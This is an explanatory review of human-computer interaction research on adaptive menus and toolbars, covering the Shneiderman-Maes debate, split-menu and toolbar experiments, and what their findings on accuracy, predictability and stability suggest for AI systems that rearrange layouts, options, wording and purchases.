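# What research on adaptive interfaces predicts about AI systems that change what people see and choose

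## What is an adaptive interface, and what do AI systems now rearrange?

An adaptive interface is a screen, menu, toolbar or other set of controls that software changes automatically to suit the person using it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built such interfaces since the 1980s and timed people using them. Some designs made people faster, while others slowed them down or annoyed them. AI assistants now compose a screen for a single question, pick the products a shopper sees, propose the next message someone might type, and pay for hotel rooms. How well the earlier findings apply to these assistants depends on what the experimenters varied and measured.

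### Who makes the change

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) classifies interfaces by whether they change during use and, if so, who controls the change. A static interface stays the same, like a cash machine keypad whose keys are always in the same places. In an adaptive interface, the system controls the change. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) gives the familiar example of the Windows XP Start menu, where Windows copied a handful of programs from the long "All Programs" list to the top level.

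In an adaptable interface, which many people call customisable, the user controls the change. A driver sets a preset button on a car radio by tuning to a station and holding the button down, and from then on the button selects that station. In a mixed-initiative interface, the system and the user share control, for example when one proposes a change and the other approves it. A mail program that detects a date in a message and offers to add it to the calendar is mixed-initiative if it waits for the user's approval.

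The labels "adaptive" and "adaptable" fit single features better than whole products. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) describes SUPPLE, a program that drew dialog boxes automatically. Its print dialog copied the settings a person used most into a section at the top, which is adaptive. It also let the person drag in a control from another window, which is adaptable.

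### Accuracy, predictability, utilisation and stability

Accuracy is how often the system promotes the item the user needs. Utilisation is how often the user takes that item from the promoted set when it is there. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, calculated utilisation by dividing the number of times a person clicked the right button on the adaptive toolbar by the number of times it was there to click. The two are measured separately because even a very accurate toolbar doesn't help someone who never looks at it. If a toolbar holds the needed button for 35 of 50 clicks, and the user takes it from there on 28 of those 35, accuracy is 70% and utilisation is 80%.

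Predictability is how easily users can tell what the system will do next. Gajos and colleagues tested two extremes. One toolbar always showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule people can remember, and the other changed its buttons at random.

Spatial stability is the degree to which familiar items stay where the user learned to find them. Findlater and Gajos describe the ways to adapt a pull-down menu, which differ considerably in how much stability they give up. Software can reorder the whole list by frequency of use, enlarge the likely items, move a few of them to the top, or hide the unlikely ones, as Microsoft Office 2000 did. All of these disturb the layout. Software can also leave every item in place and colour the likely ones, or show them immediately while the others fade in. A split interface copies the predicted items into a marked area and leaves the rest of the screen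 unchanged, so the user can select an item there or in its usual place.

An interface can be predictable without being stable. A toolbar of recently used buttons, for example, follows a rule that anyone can understand, but its contents may change after nearly every click.

### The Shneiderman and Maes debate

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated publicly at two conferences whether software should take the initiative at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. Maes directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory and had co-founded Firefly, a company whose software recommended entertainment.

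Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. Users see the objects of interest on the screen, point at them, see the result within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse any step. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) explains why adaptation threatens this way of working. Even an occasional surprise is disruptive, because users must stop to see what has happened. They may then grow anxious, since they cannot tell what will change next or how to restore the old state. Asking permission first helps, but it also interrupts them.

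Shneiderman's best argument, which has not weakened since 1997, was about responsibility. People who can see and steer what a system does can answer for the outcome, and he complained that the promoters of agents usually avoided saying who would answer for a failure. His second argument was about discovery. He illustrated it with a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted their ages against the days officials took to settle a treatment plan. His team suspected that the odd yellow lines across the chart were a bug, then found that they marked drug arrests made in one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anybody could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. That was a fair point in 1997, but it is weaker now because a current AI model would probably find the cluster if someone asked it to look for oddities.

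Maes defined a software agent as a program that holds information about a user's habits and interests, acts on it without being asked, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. Her best argument was that overloaded people have to delegate, as they already do in offices and elsewhere. People had more and more to keep track of, the typical user had less and less training, and the World Wide Web was too large and disorderly to present as sliders and buttons. She said a better interface would not remove the need to delegate, because even with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine, she would still want somebody else to repair it.

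She acknowledged that someone who never repairs a car learns nothing about cars, but she thought this acceptable as long as a mechanic is always available. Nearly every worry about relying on AI systems depends on whether their help will always be available too.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software may adapt below the surface, as a car's engine controls do, if what the user does and sees stays the same. Maes insisted that an agent supplements a good interface and never replaces it, and that users must be able to understand and bypass the agent. She had also chosen tasks in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she did not expect agents always to be right. She attributed much of the disagreement to the fact that he studied trained professionals working with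 well-ordered data, while she studied casual users of a messy web.

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built on this partial agreement by having a program calculate when to act. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, which read the e-mail on the screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate and the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

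Leave out the option of asking, and the rule is short. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let *B* be what the user gains when the software acts on a goal they do have, and *C* what they lose when it acts on a goal they do not have, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is to say when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

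If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act only when it is more than 75% sure the action is wanted. If the harm is only a tenth of the benefit, being 10% sure is enough. Maes had picked problems with a small *C*, while Shneiderman had in mind cockpits and control rooms, where *C* is very large. But some of Shneiderman's concerns are hard to include in the formula, because a person's sense of responsibility and mastery erodes over many uses and the loss does not show up as harm from any single action.

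The argument has carried over to language models, with some of the same people taking part. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, still objects to the word "agent". He wants chatbots to show panels of goals, styles, tones and formats in addition to the blank text box, since most users don't know that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles. He also prints a reply from the information scientist Chirag Shah, who accepts that AI is a tool but argues that, unlike a hammer, it can "reshape what users believe they know".

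In 1995, Maes told an interviewer that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something they did not want. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers put the remark to her again three decades later. She remains optimistic about agents in general, but MIT News quotes her as saying that the ones on sale are "not at all optimized for human-design issues". *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) treats these commercial products as a new round of the interface agents of the 1990s. *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)* (Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, 2025) announces a workshop on combining the two approaches. Henry Lieberman, who helped organise it, built one of the MIT agents and was in the audience in 1997.

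### Layout, options, wording and actions

AI systems now change the layout of the screen, the set and order of the options, the wording offered to the user, and the action itself. OpenAI's products include a current example of each.

Adaptive interfaces have long changed layout, but AI systems do it by a new method. SUPPLE chose the sliders, tabs and positions in a dialog box, but a programmer had already specified what the box could do. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) points out that systems built on language models can also make controls that did not exist before the request. A generated interface is a screen, form or tool that an AI model composes for one request. ChatGPT has produced them since October 2026 under the name Intelligent UI, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

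ChatGPT changes the options people choose from when they shop. It shows product listings inside the conversation, and since 1 October 2026 clothing listings have included a button that lets shoppers see the item on a photograph of themselves. Someone who asks for a sweater sees the sweaters ChatGPT lists, in the order it lists them. Verified businesses can use Business Hub to connect their product feeds and see figures on mentions and website clicks, according to the 10 November entry in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Sellers have a financial interest in what shoppers choose, but nobody earned money from which command a user chose in the menus of the 1990s.

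Composer predictions, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, suggests wording for the user's next message. After Codex answers, a suggestion may appear in the message box, where the user can press Tab to accept it and then edit it before sending. OpenAI released the feature in beta to adult Pro subscribers on 9 October 2026, with it turned on by default.

"Dots", always-on agents that work towards a goal between conversations, go furthest in acting for the user. A dot can now pay for purchases with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026. The user first reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. By the definitions above, the payment is mixed-initiative. If the dot is buying a sweater, though, the choice of sweater may not be, because by the time the user is asked to approve it, the dot may have passed over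 dozens of others that the user never saw. In Kasbah, an agent marketplace that Maes described in 1997, the user gave instructions at the start. For example, a seller told the agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months.

Others have classified adaptation in similar ways. The categories in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia include adapting the interface, recommending objects, tailoring information and taking over routine tasks. The slides have no category for a sentence that the system drafts and the user sends as their own.

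### Why menus are weak evidence about shopping

Nearly all the classic experiments were about layout. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) considered only systems that adapt "the presentation of the functionality". They listed seven earlier studies, from 1985 to 2005, and marked two as favourable to adaptation, two as unfavourable and three as mixed or unclear. Findlater and Gajos explicitly exclude recommender systems, which pick films or products for people.

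Findlater and McGrenere's experiment illustrates the limits of this work. They took real menu choices from an office assistant's records in Microsoft Word and disguised the commands, so that New in the File menu became Paris in a menu of cities. The screen then showed each of 27 participants which item to pick, 200 times in a block. The disguise was good method because it kept people's familiarity with Word from distorting the timings, but it also meant that participants had no reason of their own to choose any item. Each target was fixed before the menu opened, so the menu's arrangement could not change what participants were trying to select.

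A shopper has no such prompt and decides what they need partly by looking at the list, which makes the system's accuracy hard to measure. If a company counts the purchases that came from its listings, the count rises both when the system guesses well and when people take what they see. Clicks alone cannot separate the two. Horvitz's formula has the same problem, because *p* is the probability of a goal the user already has.

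The consequences of mistakes also differ. When software fails to promote a command in a split menu, the user can still find it further down with a moment's delay. A shopper may never see a product that is missing from a list of recommendations, and a wrong purchase costs money.

So the older findings about adaptive interfaces do not all apply equally well to AI systems. Those that depend on people remembering an item's position have little relevance to a suggested sentence, which has no familiar place to move from. Findings about how people learn to use or ignore a promoted item, depending on how often it has been right, look more likely to hold for options, wording and actions, because they depend on learning from experience and much less on menu layout. This is still an argument from analogy, and it needs to be tested on people who are shopping, writing and delegating.

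## When does an interface that rearranges itself make people faster or slower?

The first rigorous experiment on this question found that people were faster with an adaptive interface. Greenberg and Witten (1985), in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, had people look up names in a large telephone directory by choosing from a series of menus. One version kept the same menus throughout. The other tracked which names a person looked up often and let them reach those names through fewer menus.

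To see where the saving comes from, suppose the directory holds 1,000 names and each screen offers ten choices. With a fixed layout, every name takes three choices to reach. Now suppose five favourite names make up half of a person's look-ups, and the software puts them on the first screen. Each of them takes one choice, and even if every other name takes four, the average falls to 2.5. *Personalizable Directories* (Witten, Greenberg and Cleary, 1983) had already described its directory as a way to cut the average number of selections. The later experiment showed that people benefited overall from the shorter paths, even though the menus kept changing.

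In his thesis, *User Modeling in Interactive Computer Systems* (1985), Greenberg concluded that adaptive systems "can be far superior" to fixed ones, at least for a directory like this. He and Witten were more careful when they wrote together, calling the experiment a pilot study of a highly constrained system whose results might not carry over to other interfaces. *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus* (Findlater, 2004) adds that the task suited adaptation unusually well, because the software needed only a simple model of the user and that model stayed stable.

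### Reordered menus and split menus

The next experiment had the opposite result. *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989) gave 63 people 24 tasks in a menu-driven program. For twelve tasks the menu items stayed in a fixed order, and for the other twelve the program kept re-sorting them to put the most-used items at the top. People who started with the moving menus were significantly slower on the first twelve tasks than people who started with the fixed ones. On the second twelve, the type of menu made no difference to speed. Even so, 81% preferred the fixed menus, and some said the changes disoriented them.

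Surprisingly, the slowdown affected people who were new to the program and had no habits to disrupt. This was probably because the fixed menus were in alphabetical order. Newcomers know roughly where to look in an alphabetical list, but they can no longer use that knowledge when the list is re-sorted by frequency.

*Split Menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994) moved up to four favourites above a dividing line and left everything else below it, with both parts in their usual alphabetical order. The favourites no longer appeared in their old places, whereas the split interface defined earlier copies them. The menu changed only once.

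Sears and Shneiderman first tested rearranged font menus at the University of Maryland and at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Seventeen people used their ordinary menus for four weeks while software counted their choices, then used the rearranged menus for five more weeks. In the word processor MacWrite, the mean time to pick a font fell from 3.6 seconds to 1.5. In Microsoft Word it fell from 3.0 to 2.2 at Maryland and from 2.9 to 2.4 at NASA. Even people who had used the alphabetical menus for years saved time, and of the 13 who gave an opinion, only one preferred the old arrangement. The study was small, with about 500 recorded selections. Sears and Shneiderman also discarded the first fifth of the selections made after the change as practice, so the savings leave out any time people lost while getting used to the new menus.

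In the laboratory, 36 people picked words from 15-item menus in which three favourites accounted for 60% of the choices. When the favourites fell near the bottom of the alphabet, people ended up taking 1.67 seconds per choice with the alphabetical menu and 1.43 with the split menu. When the favourites were already near the top, the times were 1.38 and 1.39 seconds, so splitting the menu made almost no difference. A third menu listed every item by frequency in a fixed order. People were slower with it than with the alphabetical menu when the favourites began near the top, and they liked it least of the three because the order looked random to them. Mitchell and Shneiderman's moving menus also looked random, so movement alone may not explain why people disliked them.

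Sears and Shneiderman also worked out how much time a split menu should save. They reasoned that people go straight to an item they know, so the time rises with the logarithm of its position, as it does for pointing movements in general. For an item they don't know, people scan down the list, so the time rises in a straight line. With *T* in seconds and *n* for the item's place in the menu, their measurements gave

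familiar items: *T* = 0.948 + 0.199 log₂ *n*

unfamiliar items: *T* = 1.339 + 0.042 *n*.

Moving a familiar item from eighth place to first saves about 0.6 seconds each time someone picks it. Pushing an unfamiliar item down four places to make room adds about 0.17 seconds each time someone picks that one. The expected saving for a whole menu is the sum of these gains and losses, each multiplied by the share of choices that go to that item. The predicted savings were very close to those measured for individual items, although other combinations of linear and logarithmic functions fitted about as well.

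The formula has no term for relearning, so it assumes people know where a favourite has moved. That assumption is reasonable for a menu that changes once, but much less so for one that may change after every selection.

### Findlater and McGrenere's three menus

Findlater and McGrenere tested menus that keep rearranging themselves in a 2004 experiment with disguised Word commands. Each of the 27 participants completed a sequence of 200 selections twice with each of three split menus. The first run was a warm-up, and the main results came from the second.

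The top of the static menu held the four items that participants would need most often in the coming sequence. The top of the adaptable menu started empty, and participants could fill it themselves with arrow buttons during the break between the two runs. The adaptive menu started with the same four items at the top as the static one, then adapted according to a rule.

The rule reserved two of the top four places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. If someone picked an item that was already at the top, nothing moved. If they picked one from lower down, it moved to the top as a recent item and replaced one of the four. To choose which one, the software compared the total uses of the recent item that had gone longer without use and the less popular frequent item. If the recent item had fewer uses, it dropped out. Otherwise the frequent item dropped out, and the recent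 one took its place among the frequent items.

In the second run, people took a mean of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable menu and 332 with the adaptive one. The table below gives mean seconds per 200 selections. Its last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the means for all 27 people and for the 22 who customised.

| Menu | First run, all 27 | Second run, all 27 | Second run, the 22 who customised | Second run, the other 5 (calculated) |
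| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 327 | 307 | 302 | 327 |
| Adaptable | 411 | 319 | 301 | 398 |
| Adaptive | 354 | 332 | 327 | 353 |

People were 21 to 29 seconds faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one, whatever order they used them in. Results for the adaptable menu depended on the order. People who had already used another menu were 27 to 29 seconds faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, and about as fast as with the static one. People who used the adaptable menu first were 42 seconds slower with it than with the static menu. Four of the five people who failed to customise properly were in that group, and Findlater and McGrenere suggest that they had not yet seen the benefit of having favourites at the top. Those who did customise were as fast as they were with a menu designed with full knowledge of the task. The timings exclude the customising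 itself, which took an average of 142 seconds.

Error rates hardly differed. Overall, 15 people preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive and four the static, although the static menu had the shortest mean time. Sixteen thought they had been most efficient with the adaptable menu. Fifteen called the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained in their comments that it was inconsistent.

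The adaptive menu added about 25 seconds over 200 selections. The task came from an office assistant's records, in which 200 selections represented roughly four weeks' use of those three menus. Hardly anyone would notice losing 25 seconds a month. The frustration matters more, because annoyed people turn features off.

### Why the baseline matters

Findlater and McGrenere's finding that adaptive menus are slower depends on the static menu they used for comparison. That menu contained the best four items for a sequence of choices people had not yet made. No software company knows what each customer will click on next month, and Findlater and McGrenere acknowledge that such a menu would be hard to achieve in practice.

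In the first run, nobody had customised the adaptable menu yet, so it was the standard Word layout with different labels. People took 411 seconds with it and 354 with the adaptive menu, which is 14% less. This comparison comes from the table of means, and Findlater and McGrenere did not test the difference for significance. They did note that the static split menu was 20% faster than the uncustomised one.

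The calculation makes the adaptive menu look somewhat better than it should, because the menu started with the ideal four items, which a real product would have to learn. We also can't tell from the first run whether the advantage would have lasted with practice. Results from the five people who left their adaptable menus mostly or entirely unchanged hint that it might. On the second run, they took 398 seconds with this near-standard layout and 353 with the adaptive menu. But five people is a very small sample, and four of them used the near-standard layout before they had practised on anything else, which would have made it look worse.

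So the adaptive menu was slower than a layout designed with perfect advance knowledge of what users would select, but probably faster than the layout Word's users had. The comparison with the existing layout is usually the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add adaptation to a product.

### Copying, moving and highlighting buttons

In 2006, Gajos and colleagues compared three adaptive versions of Microsoft Word's toolbars with each other and with the unchanging originals. The split interface copied up to eight promoted buttons onto an extra toolbar. The moving interface moved buttons from pop-up panes to the main toolbar, where the other buttons shifted to make room. The highlighting design left the buttons in place and coloured the promoted ones magenta.

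Gajos and colleagues expected the moving design to save the most effort in theory, because it moved only hard-to-reach buttons to easier places. But they suspected that people would find it harder to use, because it disturbed the layout.

In the first experiment, 26 volunteers did realistic tasks: completing flowcharts, colour-coding quotations and editing posters about countries. They spent so much of the time thinking that their completion times showed no clear difference between the designs, except that highlighting slowed them down on the quotations. Gajos and colleagues attributed this slowdown to a problem with their implementation.

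Opinions differed more clearly. People rated the split interface above both the unchanged toolbars and the highlighting, though the difference between its ratings and those of the moving interface was not statistically significant. The split interface also came out ahead in their final rankings, and they judged it the most beneficial and least burdensome of the three designs. Several liked being able to ignore the extra toolbar. Some preferred the moving interface because promoted buttons appeared near their old positions, where people noticed them by chance, but others were disoriented when buttons vanished from the pop-up panes.

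The second experiment by Gajos and colleagues required much less thinking than the first. Eight researchers, all expert users of Office-style software, saw a picture of a button, found it on the toolbars and clicked it as fast as they could, 52 times in each condition. The first 12 clicks only gave the software data to learn from. Gajos and colleagues left out the highlighting design because it was too slow. They made the promotions either 30% or 70% accurate by changing the sequence of buttons.

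People were significantly faster with the split interface than with the unchanged toolbars. They were also faster with the moving interface, but that difference fell just short of significance. Both adaptive designs worked better at 70% accuracy than at 30%. People also used the extra toolbar more at the higher accuracy (93% versus 81%).

The order of the two accuracy levels also mattered. People slowed down only slightly when they moved from the 70% version to the 30% version, but those who started with the 30% version sped up a great deal when they moved to the 70% one. Gajos and colleagues guessed that people had formed different strategies, and left the question for later. Practice alone could produce the same pattern. People moving from 30% to 70% gain from both practice and better promotions, while for people moving the other way, practice makes up for part of the loss. Eight participants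 are too few to tell the two explanations apart, so this is weak evidence that an accurate system leaves people with a lasting habit of using it.

These users valued different things from the first group. Their task involved only clicking, and they complained that the split interface made them look in two places. Many found the moving interface more convenient, though even some who preferred it disliked the shifting buttons. They said that buttons were easier to find in the unchanged toolbars but that both adaptive designs made users more efficient.

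### What explains the conflicting results

Copying an item is safer than moving it, because a person who ignores the copy can carry on as before. The evidence that copying is also faster than moving is weaker than later accounts suggest. The 2006 study supports the claims that copying beat doing nothing and that people ranked it first. But the split design, which copied items, did not differ significantly from the moving design in speed, or in the ratings from the first experiment. Findlater and Gajos nevertheless wrote in 2009 that the study had shown copying to be faster and better liked than moving.

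Copying can also slow users down, because they have to check the extra area and gain nothing if the item isn't there. Sears and Shneiderman considered copying in 1994 and doubted that it would help, because their users seemed to scan the top of the menu whatever they were looking for.

The pace of change matters too, and Gajos and colleagues used it to explain why split menus did well in 1994 and badly in 2004. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed once in nine weeks of normal work, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also had different baselines. The 1994 split menu was compared with an alphabetical list, while the 2004 adaptive menu was compared with an ideal split menu, which it was unlikely to beat. Because the adaptive menu started with the same four items as the ideal one, a swap could replace one of the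 best items with a worse one. Some of the lost time may therefore have come from poorer accuracy and had little to do with items moving. A separate experiment in 2008 tested how far high accuracy can make up for changes that people cannot foresee.

The clearest evidence about the effect of experience comes from B. L. Somberg's 1987 experiment, which Sears and Shneiderman summarise. Somberg compared menus whose items stayed in fixed places with menus whose items kept moving, ordered alphabetically, by how likely they were to be chosen, or at random. People were fastest at first with the alphabetical and likelihood orders, but after practice they were fastest with the fixed menus. A good order helps people who don't yet know where items are, but they stop needing it once they remember the positions. Findlater and Gajos also note that some adaptive designs help novices and can slow experts down.

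People who know a program well can still benefit, however. The eight people in Gajos and colleagues' second experiment were experts, and the split interface made them faster. It kept the layout they knew and saved them from opening pop-up panes.

The size of Greenberg and Witten's directory helps to explain why it succeeded even though it reorganised itself drastically. It had more than a thousand entries spread over many menus. Gajos and colleagues suggest that nobody could remember the positions of so many items well, so the changes disrupted little. Promoting an entry also saved whole screens of searching, whereas in a 15-item menu it saves a few centimetres of mouse movement. Findlater and Gajos report a related result from later work, in which adaptive split menus improved speed and satisfaction more on a screen the size of a handheld organiser than on a desktop one, because the small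 screen was harder to navigate to begin with.

### Interfaces fitted to people with motor impairments

The largest and clearest benefit came from an interface that adapted once and then stopped. SUPPLE, the program that drew dialog boxes automatically, had a version called SUPPLE++ for people who have difficulty controlling a mouse or trackball. It began with a one-time test of how quickly and accurately the person could perform actions such as pointing and clicking. It used the results to build a statistical model of that person's movements, then searched for the layout in which the person should complete a set of typical tasks fastest. The calculation had to include the size of every control and the distances between them, because a larger button is easier to hit but pushes other controls further away or onto another tab.

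Gajos and colleagues tested the fitted dialog boxes on 11 people with motor impairments. Participants were 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors than with the manufacturers' standard dialog boxes. They also strongly preferred the fitted ones and found them much less tiring. One participant moved a trackball with his chin and typed with a wand attached to his head. He was the slowest of the group with the standard designs, but the fitted ones closed nearly half of the gap between him and the able-bodied participants.

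The able-bodied participants were also faster with interfaces fitted to them, but they gained less and preferred the look of the originals, according to Findlater and Gajos. The standard dialog boxes already suited them fairly well. But someone who controls a pointer with their chin may find a small button hard to hit even when they remember where it is. The fitted interface changed only once, before people started using it, so they could still learn it like any other.

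### The prediction

This research predicts that AI systems that change layouts will help newcomers and people doing one-off tasks, and do the most harm where people have learned a layout. Somberg's experiment supports both halves of this prediction. Greenberg and Witten's directory and the first-run times from 2004 support the part about newcomers. The part about one-off tasks is an inference from the fact that people who use a screen only once have no remembered positions to lose. None of these experimenters studied such people.

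Newcomers benefit only if the change saves them a real search, and it can still slow them down if it replaces an order they already understand, as Mitchell and Shneiderman's menus replaced alphabetical order. Experienced users can also benefit if the system copies items into a separate area, or changes the layout once and then leaves it alone.

This evidence suggests that a form an AI model composes to answer a single question should work well if the model chooses sensible controls. A work tool that the model redesigns every morning should slow down its daily users, even if each new version would look better to a first-time user. This second prediction would be wrong if practised users were just as fast on the redesigned tool as on a fixed one of similar quality.

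## Can accuracy make up for unpredictability?

An adaptive toolbar can follow a simple rule that users understand, or it can use a statistical model that may be more accurate but whose choices they can't predict. Gajos and colleagues found in 2008 that people were faster with a more accurate toolbar, whether or not they could predict its behavior, although accuracy did not provide all the benefits of predictability.

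### The 2008 toolbar experiment

All 23 participants knew Office-style software well. As in the 2006 experiment with expert users, they had to find and click pictured buttons in Microsoft Word, but this time always with a split interface. Every target was inside a pop-up menu, and any copy of it was on an eight-button toolbar at the top right of the screen. The toolbar was so far from the ordinary buttons that people had to move their eyes to check it. At most one of its buttons changed after each click.

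Each person did four sets of 60 clicks, of which the first ten were a warm-up. In two sets the toolbar showed the most recently used buttons, and in the other two its buttons changed at random. The needed button was on the toolbar 50% of the time in one set of each pair and 70% of the time in the other. Random changes would not normally produce these accuracy levels, so Gajos and colleagues set the random toolbar's contents in advance. They intended the random toolbar as a worst-case imitation of an algorithm too complex for users to follow.

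The table below gives the average results. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and higher scores for frustration and confusion are worse.

| Measure | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the set (seconds) | 196 | 199 | 176 | 177 |
| Utilisation | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Useful | 3.36 | 3.73 | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| Improved my efficiency | 2.59 | 3.18 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
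| Frustrating | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Confusing | 4.14 | 3.24 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Predictable | 2.41 | 3.82 | 3.00 | 4.43 |
| I knew when it would have what I needed | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |
| In control | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| Satisfied | 3.86 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 5.05 |

Raising the accuracy cut the average time by about 10%, from 197 seconds to 177. Predictability made no significant difference to speed or utilisation. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for utilisation and satisfaction.

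Higher accuracy and the simple rule each raised the combined satisfaction ratings and made people feel more in control. Their other effects differed. With higher accuracy, people found the toolbar more useful, less frustrating and better for their efficiency. With the simple rule, they found it more predictable and had a better idea of when it would contain the button they needed.

Eleven of the 23 participants volunteered that the random toolbar was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. Even so, people often assumed it had a purpose and was trying to "guess" or "help". Users of an opaque AI model could also easily credit it with reasons it does not have.

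### More accurate or more predictable?

Gajos and colleagues compared an unpredictable toolbar that was right 70% of the time with a predictable one that was right 50% of the time. People were 23 seconds faster with the more accurate toolbar and used it more. They also rated it as more useful, less frustrating and better for their efficiency. They rated the predictable toolbar significantly higher only on predictability.

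Gajos and colleagues concluded that because accuracy and predictability affect different aspects of satisfaction, improving one "cannot fully offset" a loss of the other. The ratings support this, though the loss that accuracy didn't offset was narrow. People felt almost as much in control with the accurate random toolbar (4.27) as with the less accurate predictable one (4.41). But their rating for knowing when the toolbar would help was only 2.64, compared with 3.24 for the less accurate predictable toolbar and 4.24 for the one that was both accurate and predictable.

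The design favored predictability, which ranged from pure chance to about the simplest rule possible, while accuracy differed by just 20 percentage points. That makes the advantage of accuracy more impressive. But the experiment doesn't show how much extra accuracy is needed to make up for unpredictability. For example, we can't tell whether a random toolbar that was right 55% of the time would have beaten the predictable one at 50%.

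Later summaries can be imprecise about this result. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), a paper on adapting displays in mixed reality, cites the work of Gajos and colleagues as evidence that both accuracy and predictability affect users' performance, but in the 2008 experiment only accuracy did.

### Greater accuracy brings greater dependence

At 50% accuracy, people used the toolbar for 70.6% of the selections where it contained the button they needed, or about 35% of all selections (0.50 × 0.706). At 70% accuracy, they used it for 86.4% of such selections, or about 60% of all selections (0.70 × 0.864).

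If utilisation had stayed at 70.6%, the share would have reached only 49%. The other 11 percentage points arose because people were more willing to use a toolbar that had been right more often. Gajos and colleagues found a similar rise in utilisation in 2006.

A follow-up with 16 of the participants found the same change using an eye tracker. After seeing a new target, they looked at the toolbar before the ordinary buttons 66% of the time at the lower accuracy and 79% at the higher. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that people had changed where they looked first as well as where they clicked.

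Relying on the toolbar made sense because it saved people time. But the more accurate a system is, the more losing it would disrupt its users. If the toolbar disappeared, people used to the accurate version would have to make 60% of their selections another way, and they would have had less practice with the ordinary menus.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Every timed condition in 2008 included an adaptive toolbar, so the experiment cannot tell us whether people would have been better off without one. A simple model can show what the answer depends on. Let *T* be the average time to find a button in its usual place, and *H* the time to select it when the toolbar has it. Let *L* be the time lost by looking at the toolbar and not finding it. If accuracy is *a*, someone who always checks the toolbar first takes an average of

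*a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × (*L* + *T*).

This is less than *T*, the time without any toolbar, when

*a* > *L* / (*L* + *T* − *H*).

*T* − *H* is the time a correct promotion saves, so this is Horvitz's rule again, with a shorter search as the benefit and a wasted look as the harm.

In a hypothetical example, the usual route takes 3 seconds, using a toolbar button takes 1.8, and checking the toolbar without finding the right button adds 0.6. The toolbar breaks even at about 33% accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the average selection takes 2.7 seconds, and at 70% it takes 2.34, which more than doubles the time saved, from 0.3 seconds to 0.66.

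Now suppose the usual route takes only 2 seconds, perhaps because the person knows it well. The break-even accuracy rises to 75%, so a toolbar that is right 70% of the time slows that person down slightly. The accuracy a toolbar needs therefore varies from person to person.

In the model, a predictable toolbar also saves time. Someone who always knew whether the button was on the toolbar would never check it needlessly. With the first set of numbers, that person would average 2.4 seconds at 50% accuracy, nearly as fast as someone without that knowledge at 70%.

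The eye tracking suggests that the predictable toolbar saved no time in 2008 because people used the rule only a little. They looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button 41% of the time when it was random and 34% when it was predictable. If they had always looked there first, the figure would have been 40%. Working out whether a button was among the last eight may have taken more effort than glancing at the toolbar. Predictability could save more time where checking a suggestion is slow, such as reading a long draft, because people would have more reason to work out whether to skip it.

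### Designs that make mistakes costly

*H* is fixed in the model, but people also take longer to find correct suggestions when the system is often wrong. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50 names. The software highlighted four or eight names, and the right one was among them 100%, 80% or 60% of the time.

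People took 11.7 seconds to find five countries when the highlighting was always right, 21.3 seconds when it was 80% accurate and 29.1 seconds when it was 60% accurate. Much of the increase came from searching for names that the software had not highlighted. But even correctly highlighted names took longer to find as accuracy fell, averaging 2.31 seconds at 100% accuracy, 2.54 at 80% and 2.70 at 60%. Sometimes people missed the highlighted name and searched the whole list. Delays of more than eight seconds on a correctly highlighted name never occurred at 100% accuracy, but occurred 36 times at 80% and 78 times at 60%.

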